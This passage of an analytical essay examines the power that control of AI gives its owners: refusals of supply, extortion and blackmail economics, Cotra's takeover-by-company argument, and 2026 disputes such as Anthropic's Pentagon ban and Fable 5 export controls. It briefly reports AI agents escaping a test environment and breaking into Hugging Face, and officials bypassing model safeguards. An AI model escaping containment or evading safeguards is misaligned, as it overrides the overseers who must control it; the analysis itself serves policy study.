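If the Reuters account is right, Musk disagreed with what Ukraine was doing and stopped it directly, without making a threat or giving Ukraine a chance to comply. Control of something that others use from minute to minute can therefore be more powerful than a threat, because the owner doesn't have to be believed. How the owner will use that control is also harder to predict, since it may depend on one person's judgement on one day, whereas Bulgaria's exporters could at least guess what the German trade ministry wanted.

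### Withholding without a demand

An owner may refuse to supply something even if it wants nothing from the people it refuses, because it wants to keep a rival from using it. Suppose a company owns a machine design that any competitor would need, and earns 40 a year as the only producer. If it licensed the design to a rival, competition would push prices down and each would earn 15. The owner would lose 25 a year, but the rival could pay at most 15 for the licence, so they couldn't agree on a price. Economists call this kind of refusal foreclosure. Refusing makes less sense if the rival would serve different customers or do the job much better, because the owner could then earn more from the licence than it lost.

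The owner may also withhold AI systems because it wants to use them itself. If a hospital pays 5 for an hour of computing that is worth 8 in the owner's own research, the owner loses 3 by selling it. The hospital can't get its hours back by cooperating, because the owner isn't punishing it, but it might if it could pay more than 8. If the owner's own uses keep getting more valuable as AI improves, customers could be priced out.

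These refusals may produce leverage anyway. A hospital that sees another lose its computing has a reason to become the kind of customer the owner would keep supplying. Governments also sometimes withhold goods mainly to weaken an opponent, as the United States has done with advanced chips for China. Such a policy can succeed even if the opponent doesn't change its behaviour.

### Living at someone's mercy

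The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can lose their freedom even if a cutoff never happens. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes freedom as not being dominated, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices as they please. His classic example is a slave with a kind master. The master never gives an unwelcome order, but the slave can still act only with his permission and has to keep him happy.

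On this view, the invented region is unfree with respect to the firm even if the firm renews its contract every year and never asks for anything. The legislators may still choose their words carefully whenever they talk about the firm. A promise of generosity would not help, because the firm could change its mind. The region would need either something it could enforce, such as a legal right to supply, or another supplier. Pettit can explain in the same way why a supermarket doesn't dominate its shoppers. It could ban any of them tomorrow, but they would go to another shop.

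The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that the likelihood of interference is what matters. On their view, if the firm would certainly never stop the clinics, whatever the legislators did, it has not taken any options away from the legislators. I find this hard to apply to a real firm, because the region can't know what the firm's next directors will want. But the objection shows why Pettit's view is stronger than the claim that the firm has leverage, because leverage changes what people do, while Pettit thinks something is wrong even if they would have done the same anyway.

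### How cutoffs wear out

The main reason to doubt that this power would last is that each cutoff prompts people to look for substitutes. In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) criticised his own earlier book for overlooking the forces that work against dependence. He thought a dependent country would eventually concentrate on escaping, while the dominant country would have many other concerns. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, sees governments trying to escape now by moving trade to friendly partners, building their own chip industries and stockpiling rare earths.

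In July 2025, three months after China's new export licences, the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in the rare-earth company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In March 2025, shares in the European satellite company Eutelsat more than tripled within days after reports that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink in Ukraine. But Eutelsat was not a ready substitute, because it had around 600 satellites in low orbit and Starlink had about 7,000.

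In their paper on fragmentation, Clayton and colleagues model what happens when countries anticipate coercion. Each country subsidises its own suppliers and restricts those of the dominant country, and in the simplest version they all cut themselves off completely. This protects them but wastes the benefits of a shared system, and they would all be better off if coercion were impossible. The dominant country also loses, because it has no power over countries that have left. It can do better by committing to use its power sparingly, for instance through an international organisation, so that others feel safe enough to stay. A controller of productive AI might do the same, in which case we could infer little about its leverage from years without a cutoff.

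Full independence may not be necessary. Since the last few percentage points of control matter most, a country that bought 15% of a critical input elsewhere could take away much of the supplier's power. Akimitsu also finds that reserves are less concentrated than refining for every mineral with reported reserves. Other countries could therefore build refineries if they were willing to pay for them.

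Some parts of the AI supply chain look much more concentrated than others. Akimitsu measures concentration with an index that Hirschman invented, which sums the squares of suppliers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when there is only one supplier. Use of frontier models, the most capable general AI models, scores about 1,150, equivalent to roughly nine suppliers of equal size. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000. A business that lost access to one model today could usually switch to another, but a country would need many years to replace the chip-printing machines.

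Advanced AI might also help customers escape faster by letting them design substitutes in months instead of years. But Hirschman's point about attention would apply less, because a controller with millions of AI systems could watch every customer for signs of preparing to leave. And if the best engineering help came from the controller's own systems, the controller could withhold that help too.

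## When could control of AI be used for extortion or blackmail?

A controller could also make demands of people who want nothing from it. Suppose the invented firm's AI systems break into the computers of a port city that has never been its customer. The firm tells the mayor it will stop the cranes unless the city gives it some waterfront land. The city can't escape the threat by switching suppliers.

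### How a threat of harm differs from a refusal

Extortion means demanding something by threatening harm that the target would not otherwise suffer. In blackmail, the threatened harm is usually the release of information. If the firm vanished, the region that relies on its clinics would be in trouble, but the port would be safer. The port would be better off if it had never encountered the firm, which is rarely true of a customer, even one who is badly overcharged.

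An extortionist can leave its target worse off than the target would be on its own, which a supplier can't do just by needing its customers less. If a port earns 100 a year on its own and an attack would cost it 40, refusing the extortionist's demand could leave it with 60, so it might pay up to 40 to avoid the attack.

An extortionist often gains nothing by carrying out a threat, whereas a merchant who refuses a low price can still sell the goods to somebody else. Suppose a firm whose AI runs a city's cranes threatens to stop them unless the mayor gives it land. If it stops the cranes, it gets no land, and the police may investigate. The mayor knows this, so he has to decide whether to believe the threat.

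### How likely does the threat have to be?

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture first given in 1959, analyses this decision. One of its examples is a New York bank robbery of December 1958, which Bill Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* retells. A "little old lady" handed a teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid and two accomplices, and he gave her $3,420.

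In Casselman's numbers, handing over the money costs the teller 20 and an attack would cost him 100. Refusing costs him nothing if she is bluffing. If he thinks she will attack with probability $p$, refusing costs him $100p$ on average, so he should pay if $p$ is more than 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. In general it is

$$p^*=\frac{c}{L},$$

where $c$ is the cost of complying and $L$ is the loss if the threatener carries out the threat. This is the condition for giving in to a cutoff, in the special case where complying removes the danger completely.

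A threat needs very little credibility when the demand is small. If the teller would have lost only 1 by giving in, he should have done so even if he was 98% sure that the woman was bluffing. A controller that could do enormous damage might therefore get minor concessions with threats that hardly anyone believed.

The threshold also depends on who pays. *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013), a column by the economist Tim Harford, reports that police arrested the woman at a second robbery and found that her glass contained tap water. Harford points out that the teller had little to lose by handing over the money because it wasn't his. Banks responded with locks and alarms that their staff could not override.

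Blackmail can make an official give up something worth far more to the public than to him. Suppose a firm threatens to publish a mayor's medical records unless he gives it a piece of city land. The land is worth 1,000 to the city, but the mayor himself would lose only 2 by giving it away, and he would lose 50 if the records were published. Counting only his own losses, he would do better to give in if he thinks the chance of publication is above 4%. If a dozen people had to approve the concession, the firm would have to find something damaging on most of them.

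In practice, neither side knows the other's numbers. The 1987 article *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* gives the concept of critical risk a firmer basis by modelling a nuclear crisis in which each side has incomplete information. Its results conflict with several earlier analyses, which had concluded that the more resolute side would win.

### Making a threat believable

Ellsberg described four ways to make a threat more plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can irrevocably commit to carrying out the threat, or stake something it would lose by backing down. It can also appear irrational, or leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do.

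The economist Thomas Schelling had reached similar conclusions in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A bargainer can gain by giving up options, like an army that burns the bridge behind it so that the enemy knows it can't retreat. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling added that it does not always help to be seen as rational and in control of yourself. In his example, from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, the police leave a bomb-maker alone because he carries explosives and they believe he would set them off.

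An obedient AI system does little to help its owner commit to a threat, because the owner can cancel the order. If a firm tells a mayor that its systems will stop the city's cranes on Friday, the mayor knows that the firm can still call this off on Thursday night. To bind itself, the firm would need systems that ignored its later instructions, which would mean giving up some of its control over them.

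Better prediction may not help the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that people might benefit if an AI system could predict them perfectly but they could not inspect it. A mayor who had firmly decided never to pay could rely on the system to predict his refusal, while he could not verify any commitment the system made. This assumes that the mayor can commit to never paying, which is hard for someone who has to answer to voters.

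AI could still make threats more believable by making them easy to carry out. If the firm can stop the cranes with almost no effort or expense and nobody can prove who did it, even a small benefit, such as frightening the next port, would be reason enough to do it.

### Paying someone who can't promise to stop

Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* stresses that a threat works only if the victim expects to avoid the harm by complying, so it has to come with an assurance, even an unspoken one. Blackmailers find that assurance hard to give. If a firm blackmails a mayor with his records, he can't check whether it has deleted every copy, and it can come back next year with another demand.

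As with cutoffs, such doubts make giving in less worthwhile. Complying would cost Casselman 20, and publication would cost him 100. With a 30% chance that the firm will publish even after he complies, he should comply only if he thinks publication is more than 50% likely after a refusal. If he also expects two more demands of 20 each, the threshold rises to 90%. A blackmailer nobody trusts may therefore get nothing, even with a very damaging secret.

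Paying a ransom does not always end the extortion. In early 2024, criminals broke into the systems of Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments in the United States, and its owner paid them about $22 million. Within weeks, a second group said it had the stolen data and demanded more money.

*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener that can carry out its threat only once and can't commit to punishing a refusal or to holding back after a payment. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the victim pays nothing because it knows the threatener wouldn't follow through.

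Now suppose the blackmailer would gain by carrying out its threat. Say a rival would pay it 9 for a company's secret, and the company would lose 100 if the rival got it. If the company and the blackmailer both know that the company can make at most five yearly payments, the blackmailer will sell the secret after the fifth, since no more payments will come. So the company won't make the fifth payment. Then the blackmailer has no reason to wait after the fourth, so the company won't make that one either, and so on back to the first. The company pays nothing, and the blackmailer sells the secret immediately.

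If the payments have no final date, they can continue indefinitely. Suppose both sides value money next year at 90% of money now. A payment of 1 every year, starting next year, is then worth 9 to the blackmailer, which is just enough to stop it from selling the secret. The company would pay up to 10 a year, because 10 now and every year after that is worth 100. Any yearly payment between 1 and 10 could therefore last, though the blackmailer keeps the secret only because it expects further payments.

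The model leaves out reputation. A controller with many possible targets might carry out a threat against one of them, even at a loss to itself, to frighten the rest, as a country can with sanctions. It might also keep its word after a payment so that later victims would think paying was worthwhile.

### Private information

People tell AI services about their illnesses, debts and affairs, and companies give them contracts and unreleased designs. Unless encryption or strict deletion rules prevent it, whoever controls such a service may be able to read much of this. Secret police forces needed large staffs to read people's letters, but AI could search millions of conversations for something that would embarrass a particular judge.

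The controller might not need to threaten anyone. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI for 48 years, and many American politicians believed he had a file on them, which gave them a reason to leave him in his job.

Secrets don't always give their holder power. In November 1964 the FBI anonymously sent Martin Luther King recordings from his hotel rooms, with a letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. His wife found the package in January 1965, but King carried on, and that March he led thousands of people from Selma to Montgomery to demand voting rights. FBI officials also offered journalists material about him, but they did not publish it. Someone whose AI systems also chose what people read would depend less on journalists to spread such material.

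### Superior attack

A controller's AI systems might also be better at breaking into a target's computers than the target's systems are at defending them. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, writes that AI systems can now find a huge range of vulnerabilities in important software, citing Anthropic's work on its Mythos Preview model. Developers therefore have to use AI to find and fix the flaws before attackers can exploit them. But this evidence is only about finding flaws, and disabling a port or a power grid takes more than that.

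Cotra also says the leading companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. A hospital without access to any of their best models could be much further behind, so it matters who gets those models first.

Even a small gap can be dangerous when an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws that the firm's model can find, and the hospital's own model finds and fixes each of them with a probability of 99%. The chance that at least one remains is

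$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

If the hospital's model caught 99.9% of the flaws, the chance would fall to about 10%. These figures assume that the model misses flaws independently and that a single flaw is enough, but well-designed systems have several layers of defence.

Threatening to use a flaw may lead the victim to fix it. If a firm says exactly how it could stop a port's cranes, the port's engineers can start fixing the flaw right away, but if it gives no details, the city's mayor may think it is bluffing. Published tests of the abilities of the firm's AI model could partly solve this problem, since they would show roughly what the model could do without revealing any particular flaw.

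Criminals have already used AI for extortion. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The extortionist was a customer, and Anthropic closed the accounts.

### Protection from the only protector

Cotra is more worried about a company whose AI everybody needs for defence. She compares this need to that of the police, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. People may likewise need AI to defend their software, detect fraud, filter propaganda and stop drone attacks. This dependence is manageable if they can choose between several companies with equally good systems.

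If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company with a lead of a few months might end up with far more capable AI than anyone else. Ordinary institutions and other companies' AI might then be unable to defend against it. In Cotra's example, we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude."

The police and the army would then depend on one company. Cotra says that if its systems were loyal to the chief executive instead of the law, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the government. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military. She thinks this second possibility is plausible but depends on how fast AI improves.

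Her argument resembles an older one about governments. The American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, defined a racketeer as someone who produces "both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". A legitimate protector shields people from dangers it has little control over. By this standard, Tilly argued, many governments operate much as racketeers do, since they provoke or invent foreign threats and are often the largest threat to their own citizens' livelihoods.

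Tilly borrowed an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince can defend and control his subjects for 50, but he collects 75 in taxes to do it. Lane called the extra 25 tribute, and later writers called it extortion. A subject may still benefit. A merchant who pays his prince 10 for safe access to world markets is 5 better off than a foreign competitor who pays 15 for the same access.

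Lane expected the size of the tribute to depend on who owned the government. If citizens really owned it, they would keep both tribute and the cost of protection low, while a selfish monarch would collect as much tribute as he could. A company that sold protection for its owners' benefit would behave more like the monarch.

One way to apply Tilly's definition is to ask what would happen to the danger if the company disappeared. If three competitors had equally dangerous systems, its customers would still need protection, so the company would be providing a real service. If nobody else's systems could do much harm, most of the danger would disappear with the company. The same product at the same price would therefore look more like a racket as the company's lead grew.

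The company would also find it easier than a blackmailer would to get people to pay repeatedly. Its customers would renew their contracts every year with no final date, much like the endless payments in Shavell and Spier's model.

Tilly compares European states to protection rackets, but he also says that popular resistance forced their rulers to accept limits on what they could do. A company with enough AI might be harder to limit, because it might need hardly anyone, while those rulers needed local magnates to help them govern. Tilly also warned that his essay offered few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is better to treat it as an analogy than as a prediction.

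### What an extortionist has to fear

An AI company would find it harder to hide than a criminal gang, because the police can look up the addresses of its offices, data centres and directors. Even an anonymous demand would reveal the company's identity if it were for something only that company wanted, such as a particular piece of waterfront land or the repeal of an audit law.

Governments might also act before the company did. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used critical risk to analyse when the Soviet Union might launch a nuclear attack for fear of an American one. The same calculation applies to a government that fears an AI company. If the government values being left in peace at 100, being crippled by an attack at 0, and the outcome of seizing the company's data centres now at 80, it should seize them once it thinks an attack is more than 20% likely.

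A controller that makes its threats more believable therefore gives governments a stronger reason to act first. Governments lose this protection if they wait too long. If the army already ran on the company's AI, a seizure might go so badly that it left the government with a payoff of only 5. The government should then hold off unless it was at least 95% sure of an attack.

European kings faced a similar problem with lords who had private armies. According to Tilly, the Tudors disbanded the lords' retainers and demolished their fortresses. In France, Cardinal Richelieu was declaring a royal monopoly on force by the late 1620s, but the monopoly took another half-century to become effective. Governments today start with much more power over companies than those kings had over their lords, but they may have much less time.

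Criminal law gives individual victims some protection. *Competing Theories of Blackmail* (Robinson, Cahill and Bartels) explains that blackmail is a curious offence because it makes it a crime to threaten to do something legal. *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality* (Shavell, 1993) justifies the law on the grounds that it lets people act and speak freely, without fear of having to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing things secret. This argument matters more with AI services, because people who feared blackmail might stop asking AI about their health.

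Citing the American judge Richard Posner, Harford adds that a blackmail victim who isn't a criminal can threaten to go to the police. Once the secret is out, the victim has nothing to lose by reporting the blackmailer, who faces a longer sentence. Harford thinks this explains why blackmail seems to be rare, though victims who pay quietly don't appear in any statistics. The police are less of a threat to a blackmailer who is abroad, runs the police's computers or governs the country.

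Employees could expose a plot too. A company that wanted to search judges' conversations would once have needed analysts to read them, and any of those analysts might have told a newspaper. With obedient AI, fewer people have to know. Cotra suggests requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise.

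Cotra would also require companies to sell any model they use internally. The port could then search its own software for flaws with the same model the firm might use against it. This would reduce the firm's advantage, but criminals could buy the model too, and the port would have to trust that the firm had sold it the same model and had not instructed the model to overlook certain flaws. Cotra says both rules would need a third party to check compliance.

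Experience with nuclear weapons suggests that states able to do terrible harm cannot easily use that ability to get their way. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the nuclear blackmail early strategists feared never happened in the Cold War, because the superpowers were cautious, but it warns that this caution may not last with nine nuclear powers. In 2013 the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to change another state's behaviour, and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others.

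Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons work poorly for blackmail because they are bad tools for seizing territory and using them would have severe consequences for the user. AI might not have these limitations. Someone who controlled advanced AI could stop one crane for an hour or publish one page of a mayor's records, then wait to see whether the mayor changed his mind.

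## What have AI companies and governments done with the power to cut off access?

AI companies and governments have already cut people off from AI, or threatened to, though nobody yet runs a region's clinics with AI as the invented firm does. In 2026 the US military banned an American company's models from its systems, the US Commerce Department forced the same company to withdraw its newest models, and OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying a popular coding tool. Most of the people affected could switch to something else, so these disputes are a poor guide to what a controller without rivals could demand, but they are better evidence about who can cut off access and what happens afterwards.

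### Anthropic and the US military

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first developer to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the company let the military use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

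The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises Anthropic's later court petition, dates this demand to September 2025 and reports that Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two. The dispute worsened after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as that raid, and officials began to doubt that they could depend on Claude in the next operation.

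Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the dates from the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order also stopped contractors from using the products in their work for the department.

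Anthropic's leverage came from its control over how Claude behaved. A customer can break a contract and argue in court later, but Anthropic had also trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the appeals court noted that Claude had refused some requests from government users. Like the Ukrainian troops who relied on Starlink, the department had to worry that a system might fail in the middle of an operation because its supplier disapproved.

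Amodei's public statement on 26 February was further evidence that the department depended on Claude. He said officials had threatened to label Anthropic a security risk, and also to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its restrictions. That law lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. The Wall Street Journal later reported that US forces used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of President Trump announcing a ban. The department also needed six months to remove Claude, which suggests that it could not easily replace it.

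But the department had other suppliers. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted its terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement on the night of 27 February. OpenAI said its contract contained limits similar to Anthropic's, although it accepted the wording about lawful use that Anthropic had rejected. Because two competitors were willing to replace it, Anthropic could cause the military difficulty for a few months but not for years.

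Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract. It had reported annualised revenue of $14 billion that February, so the $200 million contract would have been less than 1.5% of revenue even if the department had paid it all in a single year. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat. An aircraft maker that sells to the military might stop using Claude altogether to avoid keeping two sets of software, and Anthropic's executives told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. The government had strengthened its threat by involving other customers, much as the powerful states in Clayton and colleagues' model do by involving suppliers.

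Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company. National Law Review explains that the law in her case concerned sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", a term that did not describe a supplier openly enforcing its contract. Lin also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

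On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse tasks was manipulation, though he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports his view that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". He also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

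Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that under this ruling a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security, and she did not think Congress had intended that.

The military has a good argument that it can't build weapons around software whose maker decides when those weapons work. This argument would justify ending the contract and keeping Claude out of any contractor's system that the military depends on. It seems a weaker reason to bar a contractor from using Claude to draft a report for the department. Other suppliers will notice that a broad ban mainly punishes the supplier for refusing.

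Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the military was still excluding Claude, and Anthropic had kept both prohibitions.

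### Models that only some people may use

Anthropic has also withheld models from customers with whom it had no dispute. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. The first members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

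The safety argument for this is that defenders need a head start. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 dangerous flaws in hospital software, and the engineers who maintain it can fix 20 a day. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, criminals can search for all 1,000 flaws on the first day. If the engineers have the model to themselves for 50 days, they can fix every flaw first, though the hospitals still have to install the fixes.

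The case for restricting access weakens once another developer has a similar model. If a competitor released one on day 30, 400 flaws would remain, but criminals could use the competitor's model to look for them. After that, holding back the first model would mostly hurt defenders who had no access to it. How long a restriction is worth keeping therefore depends partly on how far ahead the developer is.

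A head start also benefits the companies that receive it. A bank in the programme can search its own systems for flaws. Other banks have to wait for someone else to fix the software they share, and nobody else will check the programs they wrote for themselves. Anthropic made no public demand in return for access, but a bank that hopes to be chosen next time has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, as the hospital director did in the invented region.

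OpenAI used different restrictions for GPT-6 Astra, which it said in September 2026 was its first model to reach the "Critical" level on its own cyber risk scale. It first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying users soon afterwards. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers was to have the full cyber capabilities. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that the company had recently slowed Astra's development after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

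Restricting a few abilities affects far fewer people than withholding a whole model. A hospital can use the public version of Astra to write software or summarise research, and is restricted only when it wants to test its own defences. But if someone gets around the safeguards that enforce the restriction, the public version may become nearly as dangerous as the one the testers use.

### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared

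The US government had this worry about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, were the same underlying system with different safeguards. Fable 5 passed requests for help with risky cybersecurity or biology tasks to a less capable model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to far fewer customers.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5* reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that the models were now subject to export controls. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known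 use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, although the government had decided only that foreigners must lose access. Anthropic decided that this was the only way to comply. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

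The US government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, wrote that officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It called the order a misunderstanding. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, since the government, according to Anthropic, had given the company no detailed written account of its concerns. Shortly before the order, Anthropic had publicly argued that governments should be able to pause the deployment of very dangerous AI.

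Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, or to other developers' models. Few had probably come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Still, the law firm Steptoe told readers not to let anything critical depend on a single model in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*. If the order had come two years after the launch, hospitals and software companies might have built systems around Fable 5 that they could not move to another model in a weekend.

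On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In April Anthropic had decided on its own who could use Mythos Preview, but by late June it was restoring Mythos 5 to organisations that the government had approved. The government gained this influence without owning any part of the model or the company.

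The order also shows that foreign customers can do little in such a dispute. Anthropic could argue with the Commerce Department, and American companies could complain to their representatives. A clinic in Brazil that used Fable 5 had no contract with the US government and no vote in its elections, so it could protect itself only by having another model ready.

### Cutting off a competitor's product

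Developers have also cut off business customers because of who was buying them. The first well-known case was Windsurf, an AI coding tool. In spring 2025, several news organisations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. Windsurf's users could choose among models from several developers, and many preferred Claude. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of the company's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice.

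Anthropic asked for nothing in return. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that the company was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for long-term customers.

Windsurf bought what Claude capacity it could from other providers, offered Google's Gemini model at a discount, and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. This kept the product running, but programmers who preferred Claude had to pay for it separately or use a model they liked less. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July, largely because of a disagreement with Microsoft over access to Windsurf's technology, according to press reports. The start-up Cognition then bought what remained of Windsurf and announced that Windsurf's users again had full access to the latest Claude models.

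OpenAI made a similar threat a year later. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, another AI coding tool, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. Engadget explains that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation.

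A clause in the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years, and its co-founder Michael Truell said it had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but said it would not supply any new models during that time. Its next model, Astra, was about to be released, and missing it could matter more to a coding tool than losing the current models.

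Cursor did not depend much on OpenAI, whose models handled about 5% of its user traffic, according to Truell. If that figure approximates the share of spending cut off, Clayton and colleagues' formula gives Cursor a loss, after it has had time to adjust, of about 2% if models are harder to substitute and 1% if they are easier. Within hours, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026).

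Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes several ways individual programmers could cope. They could choose Claude or another model in Cursor's settings, install OpenAI's coding extension, or pay OpenAI directly and connect their account to Cursor. Connecting an account would not work for autocomplete or background agents. Someone who used OpenAI's models only to ask questions would hardly notice the change, but a team that ran dozens of background agents on them would have to switch models.

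The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build", and the tool now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on how others could use its models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

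OpenAI therefore seems to have won a concession with a threat that would have done Cursor little harm. SpaceX may have agreed because it had no plans to train its models on OpenAI's output, and so lost nothing by promising not to. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses about what else the companies wanted. OpenAI may not have wanted to lose the revenue from a popular tool before selling its shares to the public, and SpaceX may have hoped that OpenAI would rent space in its data centres, as Anthropic already does for a reported $1.25 billion a month. If these guesses are right, both companies had more to gain from a wider deal than either could lose over Cursor.

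### American chips for China

Chips are much harder to replace than a coding model. In October 2022 the US government banned the export to China of the most powerful AI chips, including the A100 and H100 made by the American company Nvidia, as well as much of the equipment for making them. It did not offer to lift the ban if China changed some policy. A few weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

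Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the rules. One of them, the H800, could calculate about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train the V3 model it released in December 2024. The US government had banned the H800 too in October 2023, and Nvidia had replaced it in China with the H20. The H20 had much less computing power but plenty of fast memory, so it was more useful for running models than for training them.

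The Trump administration also restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. A supplier that cuts off a customer usually bears the loss itself, but here the government made the decision and Nvidia's shareholders bore most of the loss. The government could therefore maintain the ban at little direct cost to itself, although Nvidia had a strong reason to lobby against it.

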